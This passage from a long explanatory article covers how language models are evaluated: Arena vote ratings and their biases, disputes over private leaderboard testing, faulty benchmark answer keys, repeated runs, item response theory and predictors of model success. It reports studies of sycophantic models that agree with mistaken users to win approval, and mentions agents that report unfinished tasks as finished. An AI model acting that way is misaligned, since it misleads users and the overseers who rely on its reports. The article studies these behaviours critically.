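A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A leads B by 100 points, A should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64 percent, of the votes. A lead of 20 points gives about 53 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent, or odds of ten to one.

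The formula also applies to models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 percent of the time. The ratings therefore account for the strength of each model's opponents, which HELM's mean win rate does not.

The top models' ratings are often close. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, an introduction to the ranking software, includes a sample ranking from votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and the tenth model had 1,061, so voters should prefer the leader only 59 percent of the time when comparing the two. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" alongside each rank, showing the best and worst positions the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the ratings.

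Arena still ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, with corrections. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rankings have included votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons partway through since May 2026. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so the calculation now adjusts for both.

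### What the votes measure well

Each vote comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and only that person knows exactly what they wanted. The Arena is therefore a good measure of how much users like a model's answers to their own prompts, compared with other models' answers.

Experts also agree with users' votes more often than chance would predict. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that can search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In *GeoArena* (2025), which tests geographic reasoning about images, experts who could look up facts and spent three to five minutes on each case agreed with users on 78 of 100 cases.

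Rankings by votes also resemble rankings by tests with answer keys. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Its ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of capabilities across 38 models, and at 0.75 with a difficult science exam across 32. Someone choosing a model for general use can reasonably start with such a ranking.

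### Both answers can be wrong

Suppose voters were perfect fact-checkers. They pick the right answer whenever exactly one of the two is right, and toss a coin when both are right or both are wrong. Then

A's win rate = 1/2 + (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) / 2

A win rate of 64 percent would mean that A's accuracy is 28 percentage points higher than B's. The two accuracies could be 98 and 70 percent, or 30 and 2 percent. A user who needs an answer to be at least 80 percent likely to be right could rely on A only in the first case, but A leads by 100 rating points in both. Adding the same number to every rating wouldn't change any predicted win rate, so a rating of 1,500, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

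The "both are bad" button collects some of the missing information, but the ratings may not use it. In *Human level representation?*, a forum thread about the site, ehalit quoted early rating code that treated such a vote as a tie and gave each model half a win. Under this rule, a tie between two bad answers earns the models the same credit as a tie between two good ones. Ties may also reflect the question more than the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions.

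Chen and colleagues showed that people's absolute judgments of models can change while their relative judgments stay the same. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. On average, 17.1 percent of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat. "Both are bad" votes also became more common among votes from the same person, which suggests that people had come to expect more.

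New models on the site improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model at the end of that period would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical one from the start, a rating lead of about 220 points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4 percent to 20.6 percent. A user can't even infer from a rating how likely an answer is to be acceptable, and an acceptable answer may still be false.

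### Voters often cannot check the facts

People who vote on an answer may have asked the question because they didn't know the answer themselves. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations that users had rated. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, but 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of these had at least one error. Many errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but it shows how much a vote can depend on what the voter already knows.

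Voters seem to reward the presence of citations more than their content. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check about 800 conversations to see whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. They added the counts of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley-Terry model. Supporting citations were associated with an increase of 0.29 in an answer's appeal on the model's scale, and irrelevant ones with an increase of 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant association with appeal in either direction. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways.

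*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of appearance against correctness. Users supplied their own data and questions, and two models each wrote a full report with charts and tables. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users and gave 500 of the comparisons to three language model judges. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5 percent of these cases, while the individual judges chose it in 68 to 78 percent.

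That result is weaker than it looks, because with only 37 cases the users' figure has a margin of error of about 16 points, and they may have done no worse than chance. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so their own choices naturally fit that verdict better. A safer conclusion is that good charts can cancel out the advantage of being right. Users believed they were paying attention to accuracy, since they gave "more accurate" as a reason for 48.5 percent of the votes that came with reasons.

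### Length, formatting and agreement

Zilinskas and colleagues measured the effect of presentation on 137,293 French votes. They compared the two answers in each vote on features such as bold text, length and variety of vocabulary, and controlled for which models had written them. When all the features were analyzed together, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11 percent higher odds of winning. The increase was 8 percent for length and 17 percent for varied vocabulary. Between two otherwise equal models, 11 percent higher odds means winning 52.6 percent of votes instead of 50.

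Such effects matter because many models have similar scores. On the live French ranking in July 2026, adjusting the raw votes for presentation moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced this kind of adjustment, called style control, to account for answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items.

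Style control, which adjusts for formatting, doesn't turn a preference ranking into an accuracy ranking. It slightly lowered the French ranking's correlation with each of the seven capability tests that Zilinskas and colleagues used, though the differences were within the margin of error. Good models may format their answers well because clear structure is part of a good answer, so the adjustment may remove some real quality. Separating the effect of formatting from that of content would require an experiment that varies the formatting while keeping the content fixed.

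*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models include more speculative details and make more factual errors in longer answers, mainly because they run out of facts they can state reliably. Search Arena users still preferred longer answers, though this preference was about half as strong when they were looking up a fact. Extra length doesn't seem to help readers catch the errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged correctness most accurately when answers were medium-length, and long answers brought no comparable benefit.

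People also like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In the two experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of using the model again 13 percent higher.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One was told to put accuracy first, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. All four scored 53 to 54 percent on a general knowledge test. They then tested the versions on questions about common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. At the end, the accurate version was still right 81.9 percent of the time, the one without special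 instructions 59.6 percent, and the most agreeable one 8.7 percent.

Next, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they gave the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. The two agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. The policy questions had no right answers, so participants weren't choosing falsehoods over truths, and the accurate version's tone may have lowered its ratings somewhat. But if Arena voters react similarly, a model could gain votes by giving in to a mistaken user.

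### One rating for many prompts and people

A rating averages over every kind of prompt, so two models with equal ratings can suit different tasks. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general Arena. The two were about level over 544 votes, with 143 wins for the version with search, 156 for the version without and 245 ties. But users clearly preferred the version with search for factual lookups. That version is therefore the better choice for checking a date, although the overall votes don't show this.

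In DSArena, Claude Opus 5 led the overall ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes where the user gave accuracy as a reason. A user who cares mostly about accuracy would therefore choose GPT-5.6 Sol, though these votes reflect only the voters' opinions of which answers were accurate.

Groups of Arena voters also differ substantially in which of two models they prefer, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). Averaging their votes makes sense when people want different things from a speech or a poem, but less sense for a fact, which is equally true for every group. In one of the 50 fact-checked conversations, a user asked whether COVID vaccines are safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

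### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Companies can also influence a ranking through the models they enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the Arena under false names and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before it released Llama 4. LMArena responded in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

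| Disputed point | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 50 points from testing 20 variants, in a simulation (a summary box in the paper has about 100 from 10) | The simulation used an arbitrary spread; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades with new votes |
| One model entered twice | Scores of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between | The confidence intervals overlap, so this is ordinary noise |
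| Access to private testing | A few large companies tested many variants; academic labs tested none | Any provider may test, capacity permitting; Cohere tested nine models from January 2025 |
| Openness of the policy | The policy was unstated | The policy has been public since 1 March 2024 |
| Open models' share of the data | 29.7 percent for models with downloadable weights, 8.9 percent for fully open-source ones | 40.9 percent for all open models; a figure of 8.8 percent leaves out models such as Llama |
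| How often models appear | Up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons for Google and OpenAI models, 3.3 percent for Reka's | The best models appear more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience |
| Training on Arena data | It raised a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so it is not the Arena |

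The dispute over private testing is partly about luck. Suppose a company enters 20 equally good variants and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, about what Singh and colleagues saw in their own test. The best score will on average be about 19 points too high. LMArena is right that new votes remove this advantage. But if the variants differ in appeal, the winner's lead is real and will last.

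LMArena considers that a good thing, because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair if people want to know which model voters like most. But a variant may win because it has better charts or a more agreeable manner, in which case choosing among 27 variants makes the ranking a worse guide to accuracy. Neither side measured whether the winning variants were more accurate.

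The same model, entered twice, received scores 17 points apart. LMArena is right that this gap is well within the margin of error, and it corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52 percent. But other models' scores are so close that four competitors ranked between the two entries. A user can therefore ignore differences of a few places.

The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. The two shares that Singh and colleagues give add up to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's 40.9 percent. LMArena promised in its reply that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants, which suggests that the published version had not made this clear.

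LMArena is also right that ArenaHard and the Arena are different tests, but Singh and colleagues report that the two rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 98.6 percent. They also report that the extra training brought limited benefits on other tasks. So a company with plenty of Arena data could probably raise its model's rating without improving the model much on other tasks.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. The Arena's business had reached an annualised run rate of $100 million by June 2026.

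### The rules now

The Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. If those votes date from before the model's release, the site marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The site also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights the votes so that models don't benefit from appearing more often. Companies that want a score published before release must confirm in writing that they will release the same model.

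Singh and colleagues had also asked the Arena to publish every private result and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. The policy still lets providers test several variants, with no fixed limit, and the Arena shares the results of private tests only with the provider.

Some of the company's newer rankings go beyond votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. In October it added an index that counts agents' failures, such as reporting an unfinished task as finished. Another method, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 2026, replaces the voter with a program trained on millions of past votes. The program can compare models faster, but it learns the same voters' preferences, including their taste for longer answers.

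## Cleaned and repeated benchmarks: where the errors fall

Unlike votes, a benchmark with an answer key doesn't depend on what the voter knows and likes. But the key can be wrong, and then a correct answer counts as an error. Researchers have long known this. Once models scored above about 90 percent on an older benchmark, researchers tended to blame the remaining errors on the key and move on to a harder test.

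Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether mistakes in the answer key explained the answers marked wrong. They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks and cleaned them until a perfect score was possible. They call the results platinum benchmarks.

### Wrong keys and impossible questions

The fifteen sets cover school mathematics, logic, tables, reading comprehension, common sense and images. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and examined by hand every question where at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They removed faulty questions and corrected the key where it was the only error.

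Some of the benchmark errors are obvious. One problem is to find the number of bags of cookies. The problem text includes the number, 14, but the answer key has 2. In a GSM8K problem, the number of cattle stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through. An MMLU question about a curve leaves out the curve's equations.

The researchers removed 310 of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen sets without images and corrected the answer key for another 26. They found no faults in two sets of program-generated logic puzzles. They removed 86 of 250 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that deliberately includes unanswerable questions.

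The average model made about 216 errors on the original fourteen sets and 81 on the cleaned ones, so flaws in the benchmarks accounted for more than 60 percent of the apparent errors. That share was at least 75 percent in eight of the sets but only 5 percent in MMLU's high school mathematics, so no single correction works for every raw score.

The method misses any question on which every model's answer matched an incorrect answer key. Models get credit for wrong answers on these questions, so the cleaned scores may still be slightly too high.

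Newer, harder benchmarks also contain errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks. In one case, the grading program gave GPT-5.6-Sol no credit for writing a rope's tension as P/(3√6), although this equals the key's answer, √6P/18. After the physicists corrected 29 of the 50 condensed matter questions in CMT-Benchmark and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61 to 87 percent.

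The model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 47 to 79 percent, but this increase is harder to interpret. The experts examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so faulty questions that it happened to pass probably stayed in. The research group Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026).

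### Simple questions that models still failed

The 81 errors left after cleaning were real mistakes by the models. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models from January 2025 and earlier, had an average error rate of 0.75 percent on the text questions. It still missed 2 of the 274 cleaned GSM8K problems. In one commonsense question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, but the correct answer is the coffee.

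Vendrow and colleagues also found error patterns that few users would have guessed. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then wrongly rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20 percent of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Scoring the model separately on topics such as fractions and percentages would not have revealed this weakness.

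Those models are now obsolete, but the cleaned questions are still in use. GSM8K-Platinum keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 problems in the full GSM8K test. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) marks the same responses against both the original and the corrected answers.

The closest comparison for the strongest current models uses different questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 elementary questions, more than half about images, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent of its responses correct.

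This figure understates how well the model does on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual human testers correctly answered 90.8 percent of a sample of these questions. Across all 18 models, errors in reading images accounted for about 73 percent of wrong answers. In another 8 percent, the model missed a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question instead, for example by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle.

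### Seven runs out of ten

Most benchmark results come from one response per item. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) instead gives each item its own probability of a correct answer, P(correct). This is the share of correct responses the model would give if someone asked the same question over and over with the same settings. Researchers estimate it from a limited number of runs. If seven out of ten answers are correct, the estimate is 0.7, but the true value could easily be between 0.4 and 0.9.

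A model that scores 70 percent on a benchmark might have a 70 percent chance of answering each item correctly, or it might always get 70 percent of the items right and always get the rest wrong. Asking a question again can change whether the answer is correct in the first case but not in the second.

| | Every item has P(correct) = 0.7 | 70% of items always right, 30% always wrong |
|---|---|---|
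| Right on one run | 70% | 70% |
| Right on both of two runs | 49% | 70% |
| Right on at least one of two runs | 91% | 70% |
| Right on most of five runs | 84% | 70% |

If a model has a 0.7 chance of answering each item correctly, a wrong answer is due to chance and another attempt will often fix it. Another attempt changes nothing if the model always gets some items right and always gets the others wrong, so the user needs to know which kind of item they have.

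Evaluators who ask each question once cannot tell these two cases apart. Zhang and colleagues show why by working out how much a score would vary by chance if the items were a random sample from a larger pool:

variance of the score = (μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of runs per item, μ is the average P(correct), and σ² is the variance of P(correct) between items. Repeated runs reduce the variance due to chance in individual responses, but not the variance due to which items are in the test. In the example, μ − μ² is 0.21. If every item has the same P(correct), σ² is 0, and the formula gives 0.21/n with one run per item and 0.021/n with ten. If each item is either always right or always wrong, σ² is 0.21, and the formula gives 0.21/n with either one run or ten.

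Zhang and colleagues ran four small and medium-sized open models 50 times on every item of four benchmarks. On GSM8K, the models answered most items either almost always right or almost always wrong. On the other three, which need more complicated reasoning or instruction-following, many items fell in between. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the most consistent.

They also report that the best and worst of Llama 3.1 8B's 50 runs on GSM8K differed by 18.6 points. With 1,319 items and an average of 85.6 percent, chance should produce a gap of only about 4 points, so something probably went wrong in at least one run. The gap for Qwen 2.5 7B was 2.3 points, which is in line with chance.

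Repeated runs can also uncover faulty answer keys. Zhang and colleagues identified 18 GSM8K problems on which Llama 3.1 70B gave similar responses across runs but almost never matched the key. Eight of the problems were mislabelled or ambiguous. On the other ten, the model apparently made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so consistent responses do not prove that the model is right.

Stronger models show both patterns. Stump and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 each of 100 research-level mathematics questions twenty times. It solved 27 every time, 48 only sometimes, and 25 never. In many of the failed runs, it gave no answer. When it did answer, it was right 75 percent of the time.

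On Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions, the chance that four runs would include both right and wrong answers was 31 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, and 0.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra such a question again would therefore almost never change whether its answer was right.

### Ninety percent, twice

Two models with the same score can fail on entirely different questions:

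| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | right | right |
| 81–90 | right | wrong |
| 91–100 | wrong | right |

Both models score 90 percent, but they share no errors. A is the better choice for a question like items 81 to 90, which the overall scores don't show.

Real models' failures overlap more. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91 of the 100 Leipzig questions on a single run. Both failed the same 5, whereas they would have shared about one failure if their failures had been unrelated. Checking one model's answers with a second therefore catches fewer errors than you would expect from the second model's score, at least when both come from the same company.

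The same unevenness can exist between groups of questions within one model's results. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for it in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped each benchmark's questions by how similar a model's next-word probabilities were on them. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was mostly about biology. A model that is good at biology but weak at physics could therefore score higher on it than a model that is better at science overall.

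They summarise the unevenness in a number from 0 to 1 called harmony. If group i contains a share w of the items and the model's accuracy on it is A, while μ is its accuracy overall, the calculation is:

K = exp(−((A − μ) / h)²) for each group

q = wK, divided by the total of wK over all groups

harmony = −(sum of q log q over all groups) / log(number of groups)

The constant h depends on how far apart the groups' accuracies are. A group gets less weight if its accuracy is far from the average, and harmony is highest when all groups have equal weight. In the first section's example, where accuracy is 98 percent on 800 common questions and 58 percent on 200 rare ones, harmony is about 0.39.

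Harmony, however, depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on how evenly the model performs across them. If the model were right on 90 percent of both groups, harmony would still be only 0.72, because one group is four times as large as the other. The measure can also miss a real gap in accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues illustrate how an average can mislead with a model that is right on 90 percent of microbiology questions and 50 percent of plant biology questions. If those were the only two groups and they were equally large, each would be 20 points from the average and get the same weight, so harmony would be a perfect 1.

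Their experiment with removing near-duplicate questions is easier to interpret. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high harmony but changed significantly on those with low harmony, so the original averages on the low-harmony benchmarks partly reflected how many similar questions they contained.

The groups that matter may also be unrelated to topic. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyses a bAbI task in which the model must work out which animal a character fears. The items fell into three clusters that depended almost entirely on the correct answer, with "wolf" items in one cluster and "sheep" items in another. Models' scores apparently depended on which animal they tended to name as well as on their skill at deduction.

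### Item response theory

Sorting questions into groups treats all the questions in a group alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives every question its own difficulty. In its common two-parameter form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the slope, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The formula has the same form as the one used for Chatbot Arena's ratings, with a question in place of the opposing model.

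A model with ability θ = 1 has a 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88 percent, chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty b = 0 and slope a = 2. On a harder question with b = 1.5 and the same slope, its chance is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27 percent. Researchers estimate all three quantities from a record of which models answered which questions correctly.

The slopes can also help identify bad questions. A slope near or below zero means strong models do no better on the question than weak ones, which often means the question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found such questions in MMLU more simply, by comparing models' results on each question with their scores on the rest of the test.

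If researchers asked each model the question only once, a probability of 88 percent from this formula could mean either that a model with this ability would be right on 88 percent of repeated runs, or that 88 percent of models with this ability always get the question right and the others never do. The formula also gives two models with the same ability the same chance on every question, so it cannot describe models A and B in the table above. Researchers would need a formula with more than one kind of ability to describe them.

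*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, allows for several abilities. It analyses the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to test reasoning and ten safety. The analysis used no labels for what each benchmark was meant to test, but it still found two main abilities, which matched reasoning and safety.

Some questions did not measure what their benchmark's name suggests. Results on BBQ, the bias test, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety, which supports the earlier finding that reasoning affects accuracy on it. WildJailbreak contains both harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Refusing the harmful requests was mostly related to safety, while answering the harmless ones was more closely related to reasoning. In HarmBench, another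 test of harmful requests, results on the questions about copyrighted text were much less related to safety than results on the other questions.

Ai2 also tested whether BenchMIRT could predict a model's result on a question when that result was missing from the data. Its predictions were correct 79 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a method that assumed the model would do about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. BenchMIRT made almost a third fewer errors, but still got about one prediction in five wrong. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on unseen questions. All the models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

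### Should evaluators publish every answer?

This analysis requires item-level data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish, in a common format, each question, the exact test conditions, the model's response and its score. Researchers could then find faulty items and check what a benchmark measures. Regulators could check developers' claims, and users could look up how a model handled cases like their own.

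One objection is that publication makes it easier for test questions to leak into training data, so that future models learn the answers. According to the paper, developers can remove questions from their training data more easily if they know what the questions are, and outsiders can then check whether they did. Evaluators could also keep some questions private, restrict access or delay publication.

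The first part of the reply depends on developers' cooperation. Stump and colleagues, who published their questions without the answers in June 2026, expect future models to score better partly for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Private questions keep a test useful for longer, but they help users less, because users cannot see whether a hidden question resembles their own.

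The other objection is the extra work. Evaluators already have the responses, so they would only have to convert, check and upload them, and shared software can do much of the conversion. Combining data from many groups still requires continuing work and money, according to the paper. The results are also often incomplete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench*, a public table of results on programming tasks, covers 82 systems and 2,078 tasks, but only 33 percent of its cells contain a result.

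Publishing the data seems to cost little compared with running the tests, and the risk of leakage is a better reason to delay or limit publication than to discard the data. Even partial releases, such as results by topic for private test questions, would help someone with a particular question more than a single average would.

### Old questions and new ones

BenchMIRT can estimate the difficulty of a benchmark question because other models have answered it. No such answers exist for a user's new question, so applying benchmark results to it requires assuming that it resembles certain benchmark questions in the ways that affect the model's success.

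For a few narrow tasks, researchers can avoid most of this assumption by testing every possible question up to a certain size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest size up to which it answers every question correctly. A model with a horizon of 50 for multiplication has correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 50. A user who asked it for 37 × 48, with the same prompt and settings, would be repeating a question from the test.

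Most questions are not on any such list, and a model's correct answers to very similar questions can be misleading evidence that it will answer a new one correctly. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four that differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Among the twelve best models, when a model failed any question in a group, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Across all 18 models, 78 of the 108 responses to that question were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 responses to the other three.

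## ADeLe and PredictaBoard: predicting success on a new question

Item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of a question that a user has just written, because there is no record of how models did on it. An assessor is a separate program that uses the question alone to estimate, before a language model answers, how likely that model is to be right.

To build an assessor, researchers start with a model's results on each question in a benchmark. They turn each question into a list of numbers and train a statistical program to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer was right. Then they test the program on questions that were not in the training data. If the predicted probability of a correct answer is too low, a company can send the question to a better model or to a person.

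Two projects by overlapping groups of researchers have tested the idea. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for comparing assessors. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates what each question demands of a model. Both projects belong to a programme called predictable AI. Its main argument, summarised in the supplement to the ADeLe paper, is that when mistakes are serious, a predictable model is better than one with a higher average score whose failures nobody can foresee.

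### How well do people predict a model's success?

Users make such predictions informally, and several studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that they are bad at it. According to Zhou and colleagues, participants in a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini (2024) were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people tended to expect too much of a model after using it, particularly when the model was large and the stakes were high. Another study from 2024 found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that a model's explanation in support of a statement didn't reliably help people judge whether the statement was correct, and that longer explanations made people more confident regardless of accuracy.

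The models in these studies are now obsolete. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing assessors with people in future work, so their results don't show how much better an assessor would do than an experienced user.

### Why the less accurate system can be safer

Suppose one self-driving car always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while another detects more pedestrians overall but fails at random. The first car is safer if a person takes over at night, because nobody knows when to take over from the second.

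Pacchiardi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two question-answering systems. System A is right on 66 percent of questions, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B is right on 50 percent, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.029. A flat forecast, which predicts the system's average accuracy for every question, has a Brier score of 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224 for A and 0.25 for B. The assessor reduces this score by 41 percent for A and 88 percent for B.

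B's assessor therefore separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A user can rely on B for questions with a high predicted probability of a right answer and use another source for the rest. A gives more right answers in total, but its user has more trouble identifying them.

PredictaBoard ranks each model together with its assessor, using a measure that rewards both the model's accuracy and the assessor's good predictions. If the ranking used only the assessors' scores, a model that always fails would come first, because it is perfectly predictable.

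### The accuracy-rejection curve

That measure comes from the accuracy-rejection curve. For each threshold, researchers reject every question with a predicted probability below it and calculate the model's accuracy on the rest. They then plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, when nothing is rejected, and by convention ends at 100 percent, when every question is rejected.

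The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions that a user can accept while keeping accuracy on the accepted questions at a required level. The example below uses invented numbers for two systems, with each system's ten questions ordered from the highest predicted chance of success to the lowest.

| Questions accepted | A: predicted chance | A: result | A: accuracy so far | B: predicted chance | B: result | B: accuracy so far |
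|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | right | 100% | 0.98 | right | 100% |
| 2 | 0.85 | right | 100% | 0.96 | right | 100% |
| 3 | 0.80 | wrong | 67% | 0.94 | right | 100% |
| 4 | 0.75 | right | 75% | 0.90 | right | 100% |
| 5 | 0.70 | right | 80% | 0.80 | right | 100% |
| 6 | 0.68 | right | 83% | 0.25 | wrong | 83% |
| 7 | 0.65 | wrong | 71% | 0.15 | wrong | 71% |
| 8 | 0.60 | right | 75% | 0.10 | wrong | 63% |
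| 9 | 0.55 | right | 78% | 0.06 | wrong | 56% |
| 10 | 0.50 | wrong | 70% | 0.03 | wrong | 50% |

If the user requires 90 percent accuracy, the region covers two of A's questions and five of B's. At 80 percent, it covers six for each system. At 70 percent, it covers all ten for A and seven for B. Which system is better therefore depends on how many errors the user can tolerate.

When an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two systems tie. The user gains 7 − 2 = 5 by accepting A's top nine answers, and also gains 5 by accepting B's top five. If an error does four times as much harm, the user can gain at most 2 from A, by accepting its top two answers, but still gains 5 from B's top five. The user also has to find answers to the rejected questions elsewhere, which may take time.

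A stricter threshold doesn't always improve accuracy. A is right on 83 percent of its top six questions but only 67 percent of its top three, because its third-ranked answer is wrong.

The region can also mislead someone with a single question. At a required accuracy of 80 percent, B's region includes the sixth question, which has only a 25 percent predicted chance of success, because the five right answers above it keep the average high enough. A user with that question should go by the question's own predicted probability and decline the answer.

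Ten questions are also far too few to set a threshold in practice. If a model answers five out of five questions correctly, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate on such questions is below about 45 percent. Researchers should also choose the threshold on one set of questions and check it on another.

### PredictaBoard's results

Pacchiardi and colleagues collected item-level results for 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They trained assessors on one part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another. They also tested the assessors on unfamiliar material, using results for 38 of the models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard.

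The assessors were simple. Each combined one of three classifiers with one of four ways of turning text into numbers, including counts of word sequences and embeddings, which give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. This made 12 assessors per model and 492 pairs of model and assessor.

Most of the assessors were close to chance on MMLU-Pro, and only a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. None of the four ways of representing text was consistently best. Small language models trained to predict success did worse than the other assessors.

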